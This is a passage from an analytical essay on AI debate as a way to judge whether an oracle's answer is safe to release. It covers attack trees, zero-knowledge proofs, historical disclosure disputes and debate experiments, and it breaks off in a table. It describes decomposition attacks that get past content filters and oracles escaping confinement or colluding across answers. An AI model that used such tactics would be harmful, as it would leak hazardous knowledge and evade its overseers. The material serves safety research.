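
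## When an answer can be proved safe with a short argument

Many of the 161,700 routes on the small grid may fail for the same reason, so they may not need separate refutations. Security engineers look for such reasons with a diagram called an attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the diagram using a burglar who wants to open a safe. The goal goes at the top, and the burglar's options go below it, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination. Any one of these would be enough, so an OR joins them. The burglar can learn the combination by eavesdropping only if the owner says it aloud and the burglar is listening, so an AND joins those two conditions.

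The analyst marks each item at the bottom of the tree as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR is impossible only if every item directly below it is impossible, while an AND is impossible if any item directly below it is.

The hazard claim about the grid is an OR over 161,700 routes, each an AND of six steps. Suppose every route includes the same step A. "A and B, or A and C, or A and D" means the same as "A, and at least one of B, C and D", so the safety debater can redraw the tree with an AND at the top and A directly below it. The judge then has to check only two claims, that every route needs A and that A is impossible, and the sensitivity falls from 161,700 to 2.

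A step like A is a shared bottleneck, which graph theory would call a cut of size one. A cut is a set of links whose removal separates the start from the goal. Engineers who study how machines fail use "cut set" in nearly the opposite sense. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a software help page, defines it as a set of basic events that together cause the failure, so in that sense each working misuse route is itself a cut set. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) calls an attack minimal if removing any step would make it fail. Every successful attack contains a minimal one, so a debater who has blocked all the minimal attacks has blocked the longer ones too.

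### A grid in two halves

Suppose the small grid has a northern and a southern half, each with 50 substations and able to supply itself. A single line links the halves, and a switch on that line opens at the first sign of trouble. The safety debater claims that a failure would have to cross this line to black out the whole grid, and that no failure can cross it.

The judge can check the second claim by testing the switch and looking at each half's supply. The first claim is false, though it sounds too obvious to check. If the saboteur disables two substations in the north and one in the south, both halves might collapse without anything crossing the link. Of the 161,700 sets, 122,500 include substations in both halves.

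The debater can repair the argument by counting. If the saboteur disables three substations, one of the two halves loses at most one. So if the link isolates the halves, the whole grid can go dark only if a half collapses after losing one substation or none. A hundred runs of the model test the loss of each substation on its own, and two more test each half running alone with nothing lost. If neither half collapses in any of these 102 runs, no set of three can black out the whole grid. The runs take less than two minutes, compared with 45 hours for testing every set.

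The saving is much greater on the grid with 1,000 substations, where the saboteur can disable ten. If that grid also has two isolated halves of equal size, one of them loses at most five substations. That leaves about 5 × 10¹¹ sets to test, which a computer testing a billion sets a second could finish in about nine minutes. The same computer would need more than eight million years to test every set of ten substations across the whole grid.

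The physics of real grids supports some of this. In *Failure Localization in Power Systems via Tree Partitions*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2018) study "bridges", lines whose loss would split a network in two. When any other line fails, the power it carried moves to the remaining lines. The change on each of those lines equals the power on the failed line multiplied by a factor that depends only on the layout of the network and the electrical properties of its lines. Guo and colleagues use the fact that this factor is zero for every line across a bridge from the failed line. Because the factor doesn't depend on how much power anyone is generating or using, one proof covers every pattern of supply and demand. A computer can find all the bridges in time proportional to the size of the network.

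The theorem assumes a simplified model of power flow, normal operating conditions and the failure of one line at a time, but the saboteur's attack removes whole substations, each with several lines. If the bridge itself fails, the flow changes on every remaining line, so each half in the example must be able to supply itself. *Mixed-integer linear programming approaches for tree partitioning of power networks* (2021) notes that nobody has proved the result for the more realistic AC model, although simulations show that these layouts contain the effects of an overwhelming majority of line failures. That is not enough to claim safety, because the remaining failures could include the catastrophic one.

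Most real networks also have too many interconnections to contain useful bridges. However, Guo and colleagues show on a standard 118-node test network that switching off a small share of the lines can localise failures much better. Grid operators could therefore create a bottleneck before they release an answer. They would have to keep it in place, because the answer would still be public after the lines were switched back on.

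### Routes that avoid the bottleneck

The claim that every route needs step A is also a claim of absence, because it means no route avoids A. A debater can state it in one sentence but may need 161,700 checks to prove it.

Schneier's analysis of PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail, shows how easily people choose the wrong bottleneck. Users worry about whether their keys are long enough, but a longer key doesn't stop an attacker from watching the screen while the recipient reads a message, recording what she types, or guessing her passphrase. The messages could therefore be easy to read even if someone had correctly proved that the cipher is unbreakable.

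The judge therefore needs a structural reason why no route can avoid the step. In the two-halved grid, the reason is that when three substations are lost, at most one half can lose two or more. That argument covers even sets that neither debater has looked at. A failed search for a way around the step is a much weaker reason, because the bottleneck was supposed to replace that kind of search.

Attack trees don't supply structural reasons by themselves. *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) observes that analysts have relied only on human review to justify how they split attacks into parts. It proposes a formal check, as does *Is my attack tree correct?* (2017), which defines four properties that a correct tree might have and judges a tree against a model of the system. If the model omits a line between north and south, a tree that is correct for the model can still be wrong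 about the actual grid.

With a complete map of the possible steps, the dispute would be easy to settle. The safety debater would name a step, and a computer would delete it from the map and check whether any path to catastrophe remained. If no single step blocked every path, then by Menger's theorem, a 1927 result in graph theory, there would be two paths with no step in common, and the hazard debater could prove its point by showing both. Whichever side was right would have a short proof about the map, but the debaters would still have to argue over whether the map was complete.

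### Answers that add nothing new

The safety debater can identify one possible bottleneck without mapping the misuse routes, because every route requires that the saboteur could not have managed without the answer. If the debater shows that the answer is already public, every route fails. When the answer was copied from a textbook, producing the textbook is enough to show this.

Most answers draw on several sources, so the safety debater might give a citation for each of the two hundred pages. The number of checks then depends on the length of the answer instead of the number of ways to misuse it. This argument can fail even when every citation is correct, because the answer may be the first document to put those pages together or to show which of 161,700 public possibilities matters.

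Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compare this problem with an earlier mistake about privacy. People who published data sets used to remove names and assume that nobody could identify the individuals. Others then used outside information to identify them from unusual combinations of details. Each detail was harmless on its own, as each page of the oracle's answer might be.

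Glukhov and colleagues propose measuring what a reader learns from a text, instead of judging whether the text looks harmful. If p₀ is the reader's confidence in the correct answer to a harmful question before seeing the text, and p₁ is the confidence afterwards, the leakage is p₁ log(p₁/p₀), which is zero if the text doesn't change the reader's confidence. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10 to 90 per cent gives a leakage of about 1.98. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent is also ninefold but gives only about 0.02, because the reader still has almost no confidence in the correct answer.

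A zero for one reader doesn't prove that the answer adds nothing, since an expert may learn nothing from a page that tells a novice exactly what to do. The safety debater would need a zero for every possible saboteur and every harmful question, so it would again have to prove a claim about every item on a list. It can avoid this by pointing to a single public source with the same content, in a form that the same people could find and use. But operators mostly want an oracle for answers that nobody has published, and this argument is weakest for those. It would do little to show that two hundred pages of mostly new control theory are safe.

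### Answers from a short list

The operators could also restrict what the oracle can say. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a "low-bandwidth" oracle that can only choose from a list of permitted answers. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The grid's engineers could list twenty power lines they can afford to strengthen and ask which to strengthen first. The debaters would argue about those twenty short answers before the oracle chose one.

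A short list of possible answers also limits how much the oracle's answer can help a saboteur, however he uses it, though Armstrong and O'Rourke don't make this argument. Without the oracle, the saboteur could pick one of the twenty answers at random and act as if the oracle had given it. He would pick the oracle's answer a twentieth of the time, so his chance of success without the oracle is at least a twentieth of his chance with it. The answer can therefore multiply his chance by at most 20. If he would otherwise be guessing at one fatal set among 161,700, his chance rises to at most 1 in 8,085. A yes-or-no answer can at most double his chance. The bound is useless for a two-hundred-page answer because there are far too many possible answers of that length.

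Doubling the chance can still be disastrous. If a saboteur has narrowed his options to two sets, a "yes" to "Would losing 34, 61 and 88 black out the grid?" makes him certain. The danger then comes mostly from the question. The list can also reveal information before the oracle answers, for example by naming the twenty weakest lines on the grid.

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the list to stop an oracle from talking its way out of confinement. They suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do this and keeping every answer shorter. An answer too short to manipulate anyone may still be long enough to name three substations, so operators worried about misuse would have to vet the list again. The operators would also lose most of the oracle's value, because it could name a power line but couldn't present a new theory of how to keep the grid stable.

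### Why most claims of absence may have no short proof

Each of these arguments depends on a special feature of the grid or the answer. Complexity theorists have studied whether every claim of absence has a short proof. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. "Is every set of ten substations harmless in the model?" belongs to coNP, because one fatal set proves that the answer is no.

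If NP and coNP were the same class, a "yes" to that question would always have a proof of polynomial length too. That proof could replace a failed search through 2.6 × 10²³ sets, even on a grid with no pattern to exploit. Most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

When there is a pattern, the proof can be very short. Eleven people cannot each have their own chair when there are only ten. There are a hundred billion ways to assign a chair to each person, and counting shows in one line that all of them make at least two people share. Yet in some simple systems of formal logic that have no way to count, the length of the shortest proof of this fact grows exponentially with the number of people. The argument about the two-halved grid also relies on counting, and a debater who missed this might have to test all 161,700 sets.

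NP and coNP are classes of questions whose size can grow without limit, while the operators have one grid and one answer. That answer may have a short safety proof even if the classes differ. If they are equal, the proof may still be too hard to find. Some true safety claims probably have no short proof, so the judge can't infer that an answer is dangerous just because the safety debater doesn't have one.

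### Whether the list of routes can be complete

The safety debater can list every route when a rule generates them, as with sets of three numbered substations or a fixed list of twenty answers. No rule like that generates the misuses of two hundred pages of control theory. Schneier recommends building an attack tree by trying to think of every attack, giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating the process, perhaps for several months. He admits that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack". He also gives each goal its own tree, so a tree for blackouts would omit an attack that used the same theory to damage a gas pipeline. The link between north and south would not prevent that attack.

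A general test for harmful content would remove the need for a list, but *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no reliable test exists. The paper recommends that developers treat harmful output as a computer security problem, using measures such as access controls and user monitoring, instead of relying on better classifiers.

Glukhov and colleagues base their first argument on Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour belongs to a given class, unless the class contains every behaviour or none. The class of harmless behaviours contains some but not all behaviours, so no filter can correctly judge every program that a language model might write. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and receive inputs of limited length, but add that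 detecting malicious software is very difficult in practice.

Even for ideal computers, the theorem rules out only a method that is right about every program. A reviewer judging a single answer can still refuse any program she can't analyse and approve only those that come with a proof of safety. She will reject some harmless programs as a result.

The second argument does apply to outputs of limited length. Suppose a model can apply any reversible code that a user describes, and the user may know how to decode the result when the filter doesn't. Any innocent text could then be a coded version of a harmful one. A filter that treats a coded text as harmful whenever the original is harmful must therefore block everything or allow everything. Glukhov and colleagues note that this result doesn't cover filters that examine the user's input as well as the output. The judge in a release debate can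 see the question. If honest engineers asked it in plain language, no saboteur has told the oracle which code to use, so any hidden message would have to originate with the oracle.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove related computational limits in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. For some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also identify a natural setting in which filtering outputs is intractable. The result about prompts matters little to a judge who already has the answer. The result about outputs is more worrying for her, but unlike a filter, which must handle whatever a model produces, she can refuse a difficult answer or spend months on it.

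### Harm assembled from several answers

Even a careful review of one answer can miss a danger that comes from combining it with others. Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who wants a malicious program and requests its parts in separate conversations. Each part has ordinary uses, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time has no basis for blocking any of the requests. They credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea, in which several robots each perform a seemingly innocent task and together poison someone.

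The method works only if the user knows which parts to request and how they fit together. A model that lists the letters of the alphabet has supplied the parts of every dangerous text, but it has given the user no new information.

In their 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues tested a version in which an AI model does the planning. It broke questions about hazardous biology and chemistry into innocent-looking parts, put them to a larger model protected by filters, and combined the replies. An attack typically took six exchanges. On the biology questions, the average leakage was 0.95 with one attacking model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 when the same two models used a standard method of tricking a model into a forbidden reply. On the chemistry questions, splitting up the question was clearly better with only one of the two attacking models. The multiple-choice questions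 only stood in for dangerous knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have carried out a real biological or chemical attack.

According to the same paper, if each of k answers leaks at most ε, together they leak at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. Suppose that term is zero and the operators allow a total leakage of 1 over a hundred answers. Each answer may then leak 0.01 on average. If the worst single answer could leak 1, the paper's proposed defence would give a real reply only one time in a hundred and an empty one otherwise, so honest users would lose 99 per cent of the system's value. The guarantee also requires the operators to specify the harmful questions and what attackers might already know, so it doesn't cover any misuse they failed to list.

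Limiting an AI to a short list of possible answers has the same weakness. Eighteen yes-or-no replies are enough to pick out one set from 161,700, even though each reply at most doubles the saboteur's chance of guessing the right one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that two oracles could each give half of a dangerous message, with each half safe alone. They recommend checking and rewarding each answer before asking the next question. This removes the oracles' reason to cooperate, but it doesn't stop a reader from combining two accurate answers.

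Operators could vet the combinations too, but a thousand approved answers can form about 166 million groups of three. Glukhov and colleagues say that checking every combination could take an unreasonable amount of resources, even for a system limited to approved inputs and outputs. The operators may not even have every answer a saboteur could combine. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that if someone can build one oracle, others can probably exist too. A second company's oracle might tell the saboteur which substations have the fewest guards, and the reviewers of the grid answer might never see that reply.

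The safety claim therefore has to cover the answer combined with everything else a saboteur could obtain. The debaters can include earlier releases if they have access to them, but they can't inspect answers that no oracle has given yet. Debaters reviewing the next answer will have to assume that the saboteur already knows the grid answer.

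## What is given away by showing a misuse route to the judge

A debate over whether to release an answer can itself reveal what a saboteur needs to know. To prove that a two-hundred-page answer about a power grid is dangerous, the hazard debater might name substations 34, 61 and 88. Anyone who reads the transcript then knows which three to attack and no longer needs the answer itself.

### Hiding most of the answer

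For long answers, such as a hundred-page summary of an economic policy, Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters reveal only the small parts they want to argue about. If Bob's answer would have bad consequences, Alice can then warn the judge "while most of the answer is hidden". Irving and colleagues add that this is safe only if their other claims about debate are true.

Showing the judge only a small part of an answer works best when the harm comes from reading the whole text, as with an answer written to manipulate its reader, but it works badly when the dangerous information fits on one line. For example, the judge could see less than a thousandth of the grid answer and still see the only part a saboteur wants.

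Suppose the debaters may discuss the fatal set but not name it. The judge can then check only part of each step.

| Step of the route | What the debaters can show | What the judge cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The model fits the grid | Its predictions for past disturbances | Whether it is right about this set |
| The saboteur can disable all three | How well guards protect a typical substation | How well they protect these three |
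| The failure spreads | Runs for other sets | The run that matters |
| The operators cannot stop it | Results of general drills | Whether anything would stop this failure |
| The outage lasts long enough | Usual repair times | What this failure would damage |
| The saboteur needed the answer | What the public literature covers | Whether a published source names this set |

Even if the debaters call the substations A, B and C, each description they give narrows the search. If half the substations are in the south, saying that A is in the south halves the list of candidates. Seven such facts are enough to pick out one substation in a hundred.

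A hazard debater that is allowed to keep its route secret can also pretend to have one. The safety debater would see the route and could object, but the judge couldn't tell which debater was describing it correctly. She would have to either accept hidden routes and risk letting false hazard claims win, or reject the true claims along with the false ones.

The simplest remedy is to show the route in a closed room to a judge whom the operators have vetted. For a single decision, this might give away very little. Keeping the route secret becomes harder if the judge needs to consult guards, engineers and control-room staff, who would each learn part of it, and harder still if developers also use such debates for training. Irving and colleagues suggest saving human time by training a model to predict the judge's decisions, and that model would presumably learn from transcripts that contain routes.

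### Why a failed route can be worth hiding too

The safety debater also gives away information. Suppose the hazard debater proposes a set of three substations and the safety debater replies that the failure would stop at substation 12. A saboteur who reads this knows to look for a way to disable substation 12 as well. If the safety debater wins, the operators release the answer, and a leaked transcript would then give the saboteur a list of failed attacks with the reason each one fails.

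A general proof of safety can reveal even more than the hazard debater's single route, because it has to cover every route and may expose most of the grid's defences. A reader of the argument about two isolated halves learns that the whole defence depends on the link between them. A record of all 161,700 model runs shows which sets came closest to a blackout.

Software suppliers have a similar problem with the "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a program. Customers use the list to check whether they are exposed to a known flaw. *zkSBOM* (2026) cites an experiment in which even a minimal list that met the regulations helped attackers develop working exploits, with a success rate of 77 per cent under controlled conditions.

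### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without telling her anything else. Suppose a prover claims that it can colour a certain map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. The map has a hundred borders. The prover could show the coloured map, but it wants to keep the colouring secret, so it does this instead:

1. The prover swaps the three colours at random, so that all the red regions might become blue, and seals each region's colour in an envelope.
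2. The verifier picks a border and opens the two envelopes on either side of it.
3. If the colours match, the prover has lied. If they differ, the prover shuffles the colours again and they repeat the test.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one border always has matching colours on both sides, so each round has at least a 1 per cent chance of exposing the lie. After 300 rounds, the chance of missing it is below 5 per cent. An honest prover passes every time. The verifier sees only two different colours in random order, which she could have written down herself. The colours are reshuffled each round, so she can't combine what she sees in different rounds.

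Cryptographers define zero knowledge the same way. Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, explain that the verifier can compute nothing from the exchange that she couldn't have computed from public information alone. Computers use "commitments" instead of envelopes. A commitment is hiding, so it doesn't reveal the value inside, and binding, so the prover can't change that value later.

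Computer scientists can translate any problem in NP into a colouring problem of this sort. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore exist for all of NP, as *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) points out. In principle, a hazard debater could prove that some set of substations blacks out the model grid without revealing which set.

### Proving that software has a flaw

Cuéllar and colleagues apply zero-knowledge proofs to a dilemma in computer security. An analyst who publishes a flaw in a program puts its users at risk, but if she tells only the company that makes it, the company can ignore her. With such a proof, she could convince the public that the flaw exists while keeping the details secret.

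The proof treats the program as a calculation with a secret input. Baron, who managed this research for DARPA, the US defence research agency, described it to SC Media as a circuit that outputs one if the input is a working exploit and zero otherwise. The prover shows that it knows an input that makes the circuit output one. DARPA (2021) describes a demonstration in which a team worked out how to open a smart lock through its chip, then proved that it could open the lock without revealing the method.

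The Cheesecloth system does this for larger programs. Cuéllar and colleagues tested it on three already public flaws in old versions of the programs.

| Program | Steps the program runs | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 5,000 | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | 79,000 | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 1.3 million | 36 hours 45 minutes |

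The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which let an attacker read other people's passwords from a server's memory. The proof reveals an upper limit on the number of steps and something about the types of instruction involved, but does not directly show which part of the program is at fault.

Cuéllar and colleagues first had to define a leak precisely enough for a circuit to detect one. They labelled each password with the connection it arrived on, and counted a leak whenever data with one connection's label went out on another. Existing tools flag programs that *may* leak, which produces false alarms. The researchers needed a stricter test that never reports a false leak, even though it misses some real ones. A hazard debater would need the same kind of test, because it would have to prove that a misuse route does work, not just that it might.

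### Applying this to the grid

On the small grid, hiding the fatal set from a judge who has the model is pointless, because she could find it herself by running every set, which takes 45 hours. She could not do this on the grid with 1,000 substations and sets of ten. There, the hazard debater could commit to ten substations and prove, without revealing them, that the model goes dark within 64 time steps of losing them. Every run has the same length, so the length reveals nothing about which substations are in the set.

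The calculation would have to be fairly small, at least for a system like Cheesecloth. A program that runs for one second can easily execute a billion steps, hundreds of times as many as the OpenSSL proof covered. The debaters would need a simpler model or a much faster proof system.

The safety debater could use the technique too. Karthikeyan and colleagues study proofs that no combination of true and false values satisfies a given list of conditions, which is the same kind of claim as "no set of substations works". Such a proof is a chain of deductions that ends in a contradiction. They note that publishing one can expose sensitive details of the system it describes. Their method shows that a valid chain exists while revealing little more than its length. Of 510 test proofs, an earlier program certified 220 before running out of memory, and theirs certified about 62 per cent more. But the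 prover must already have the proof, and encryption does not shorten it, so a debater whose only proof of safety is a list of 10²³ runs would still have to produce that list.

An outside reviewer may not be allowed to see the grid. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) keeps the system secret and makes only the specification public. A grid company might use something similar to prove that its switch always opens in time, without publishing the design. The company would still have to show that the design in the proof is the one it built.

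A proof that an attack works on a model grid doesn't guarantee that it would work on the real one. Blockchains don't have this problem because the machine's rules are public code. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how someone could prove that a sequence of transactions drains an account while revealing only the state before and after. Because the proof uses the same rules as the real machine, the attack would work if anyone ran it there.

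### Steps that no circuit can check

Zero-knowledge proofs need a test that a computer can run on the secret route. A computer can check whether a failure spreads through the model, but not whether a tired crew would notice an alarm, because nobody has written a rule for deciding this from a description of the crew. The debaters could write one, but the proof would then show only that the route satisfies the rule, and the judge would have to decide whether the rule describes real crews. If the answer depends on an expert's opinion of this particular route, the expert has to see the route.

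A commitment can at least stop a debater from changing its route later. The usual tool is a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Any change to the document produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the document from its hash unless they can guess what it contains. But there are only 161,700 possible sets, so anyone could compute the hash of each and look for a match. To prevent this, the debater would have to include a long random number in the document.

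Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models, uses hashes in its public ledger of software flaws that its models find. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. For a flaw not yet reported to the program's maintainers, it shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company publishes the details later, so that readers can check them against the hash. Until then, readers can't tell a hash for a real flaw from a hash for an imaginary one. For evidence that the flaws are real, Anthropic relies on six outside security firms, which try to reproduce them. The firms had confirmed 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed.

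Telling the maintainers first and the public later is called coordinated disclosure. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) contrasts it with full disclosure, which tells everyone at once and may let attackers act before anyone has a fix. It also argues that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack someone found, so hiding that attack doesn't stop others from finding one. If the operators only withhold the grid answer, the fatal set is still fatal. If they tell the grid company, it may be able to repair the weakness, and the answer might then be safe to release. The repair could take a long time, however. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported, it knew of fixes for 629.

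### The hydrogen bomb article

Courts and expert panels have had to judge dangerous texts without publishing them. In March 1979 the US government asked a federal court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. The government wanted to remove only certain technical passages.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) started from a "heavy presumption" against stopping any publication in advance. The government had to show that it was likely to win and that publication would cause irreparable harm, while the magazine did not have to prove that the article was safe.

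Warren could study the article and many sworn statements from experts on both sides. He considered appointing a panel of experts to advise the court, but decided that it would only add to the opinions he already had. When the magazine asked him to reconsider in June, Warren heard the argument in closed session.

The two sides disagreed mainly about whether anyone needed the article. The magazine said that any diligent reader could find the same information in public sources. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported the government, said that the public literature did not contain the article's design. Warren agreed that some of the ideas were not public, and added that Morland had needed skill to pick out and combine the relevant facts. Warren gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The example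 also shows a risk of partial display, because an expert may need only the small part that a debater thought was safe to show.

Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized nation avoid approaches that don't work. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation.

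He offered both sides mediation by a panel of five people with security clearance, who would discuss the disputed passages. If either side refused, he would forbid publication. He issued the order that same day.

His ruling also gave people who had never seen the article reason to be fairly confident that Morland had got it right, because it called the article more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything yet published on the subject. A judge who refuses to release an oracle's answer sends a similar signal, even if she never explains her refusal.

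Other people eventually published the information, and the government gave up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal of the appeals on 1 October. The magazine published the article that November, according to Parker (2009) in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee whose advice to the US government is not binding, recommended partial display in 2011. It had reviewed two unpublished papers which found that H5N1 bird flu had more potential to spread between mammals than scientists had believed. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) reports that the board advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the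 experiments.

Here the existence of the danger was important news, because health officials could prepare for it. But researchers who monitor the virus also wanted the details. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals would consider leaving out the details only if there was a way to share them with the researchers who needed them. The government tried to set up a secure system for this but had not succeeded by the end of March 2012.

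The board met again that month to review revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) starts from a preference for open publication, unless misuse would pose a significant near-term risk or a risk too great for any benefit to justify. As in the *Progressive* case, those who wanted to restrict publication had to make the argument. The members had far more information than the public. They read the full manuscripts, talked to the authors, received unpublished data about the virus and attended a classified briefing.

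The board voted unanimously to publish one paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the other's data, methods and conclusions after revisions. The majority thought the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, while the minority thought the disputed paper would directly enable it. Both groups had read the same manuscript, and the board later wrote that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

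One member, the flu expert Michael Osterholm, objected to how the meeting had been run and complained that the information was "one-sided", CTV News reported. The board had heard that the papers would help health officials watch for dangerous changes in the virus, but nobody briefed it on whether existing surveillance could detect those changes in time. A judge in a closed debate could face the same problem if she sees only the evidence the organisers choose, and outsiders would struggle to notice what was missing.

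The US health secretary accepted the board's recommendations on 20 April 2012 (NIH, *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*), and the journals published both papers in the following months.

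## What experiments show about finding real flaws and inventing false ones

The bird flu board's split vote could not show which side was right about the danger. Researchers who test AI debate mostly use questions with known answers, so they can measure how often a debater finds a real flaw, how often it wins with an invented one, and how the judge reacts when nobody answers an objection.

### Debating a handwritten digit

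In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two AI players could see the picture, but the judge, a small image-recognition program, could not. One player named the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, and the judge decided which digit fitted those pixels better. A player couldn't lie about a pixel, but it could pick whichever pixel helped its case.

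When the judge saw six random pixels, it identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When the players chose the pixels, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. The judge's task was slightly easier in a debate, because it chose between two digits rather than ten. But Irving and colleagues also made debates harder for the honest player to win, by giving the liar the win if any of the nine possible lies would have worked.

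The liar also had to name its digit before the first pixel was revealed. Without this rule, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, and the honest player's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4 per cent.

The players could reveal only inked pixels, never blank ones. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was especially easy. An 8 contains most of the strokes of a 5 and a few more, so nearly every inked pixel in a 5 also fits an 8. The best evidence against the 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and the honest player wasn't allowed to show one. Irving and colleagues think this rule probably explains the pattern.

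The rule let players prove that something was there but not that something was missing, which put the player who claimed fewer strokes at a disadvantage. The safety debater has the same disadvantage in a release debate. Letting players reveal blank pixels would probably fix the digit game, since everyone knows where an 8 should have ink. But misuse routes have no standard shape, so the safety debater usually can't point to a single blank spot, and the closest equivalent is a bottleneck that the routes share.

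### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Later experiments used language. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes the usual design. The debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue over a question about it in front of a judge who hasn't read it. They can show the judge quotations that the system has checked against the story. Researchers compare this with "consultancy", in which a single consultant argues for one answer. The consultant has an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time.

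*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results of debate experiments. Short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy, though Kenton and colleagues note that this held for skilled human debaters but not for GPT-4. In 2024 Khan and others found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training models to debate.

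Another 2024 study, also led by Kenton, included tasks in which the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. This result matters more for a release decision than the hidden-story results do, because the judge can see all of the grid answer. In the story experiments, debaters can win by finding and quoting the right sentence from a text hidden from the judge.

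The story experiments also cannot show whether judges lean towards calling an answer hazardous or safe. Neither answer to a reading question stands for hazard or safety, so mistakes in favour of either one are the same kind of mistake.

### Debates with nothing hidden

Carro and colleagues more recently ran debates on scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Before the debates, the researchers asked the human judges what they believed and balanced the groups so that about half began with a mistaken view of the general topic.

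Before the debate, 41.3 per cent of the judges picked the true statement. Afterwards 57.6 per cent did, so the debater with the false statement still won about 42 per cent of the time. Consultancy made no real difference, with accuracy going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller improvement on claims about COVID-19, where debate raised human accuracy by 6.9 per cent and consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent.

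Judges' confidence gave some indication of which verdicts were correct. Carro and colleagues found that human judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 27.6 per cent of judgments were that confident. Combining the judges' votes raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent under simple voting, and from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when confident judges' votes counted for more. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

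AI judges were less predictable. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after it read the debates, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, debate reduced its accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent but was still wrong in about four debates out of five. Operators who wanted an AI judge would have to test that particular model, including on cases where it starts with a false belief.

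*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found a significant bias towards whichever debater spoke second. It also found that models persuaded judges more often when they argued for what they believed, even though side-by-side comparisons rated their arguments for the opposite view as clearer and more relevant. A hazard debater assigned to attack a harmless answer might therefore make clear, relevant arguments and still lose. However, neither result comes from a debate about hazards.

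### Missed flaws and false objections

A critic can overlook real flaws or invent false ones, and overall accuracy combines the two errors. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) counted them separately. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the answer was correct. An automatic test determined whether the answer was actually correct.

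Elasky and colleagues report each error as a share of all answers. Dividing instead by the number of wrong or correct answers gives the percentages below.

| Critic and judge | Critic accepted a wrong answer | Critic rejected a correct answer | Judge accepted a wrong answer | Judge rejected a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
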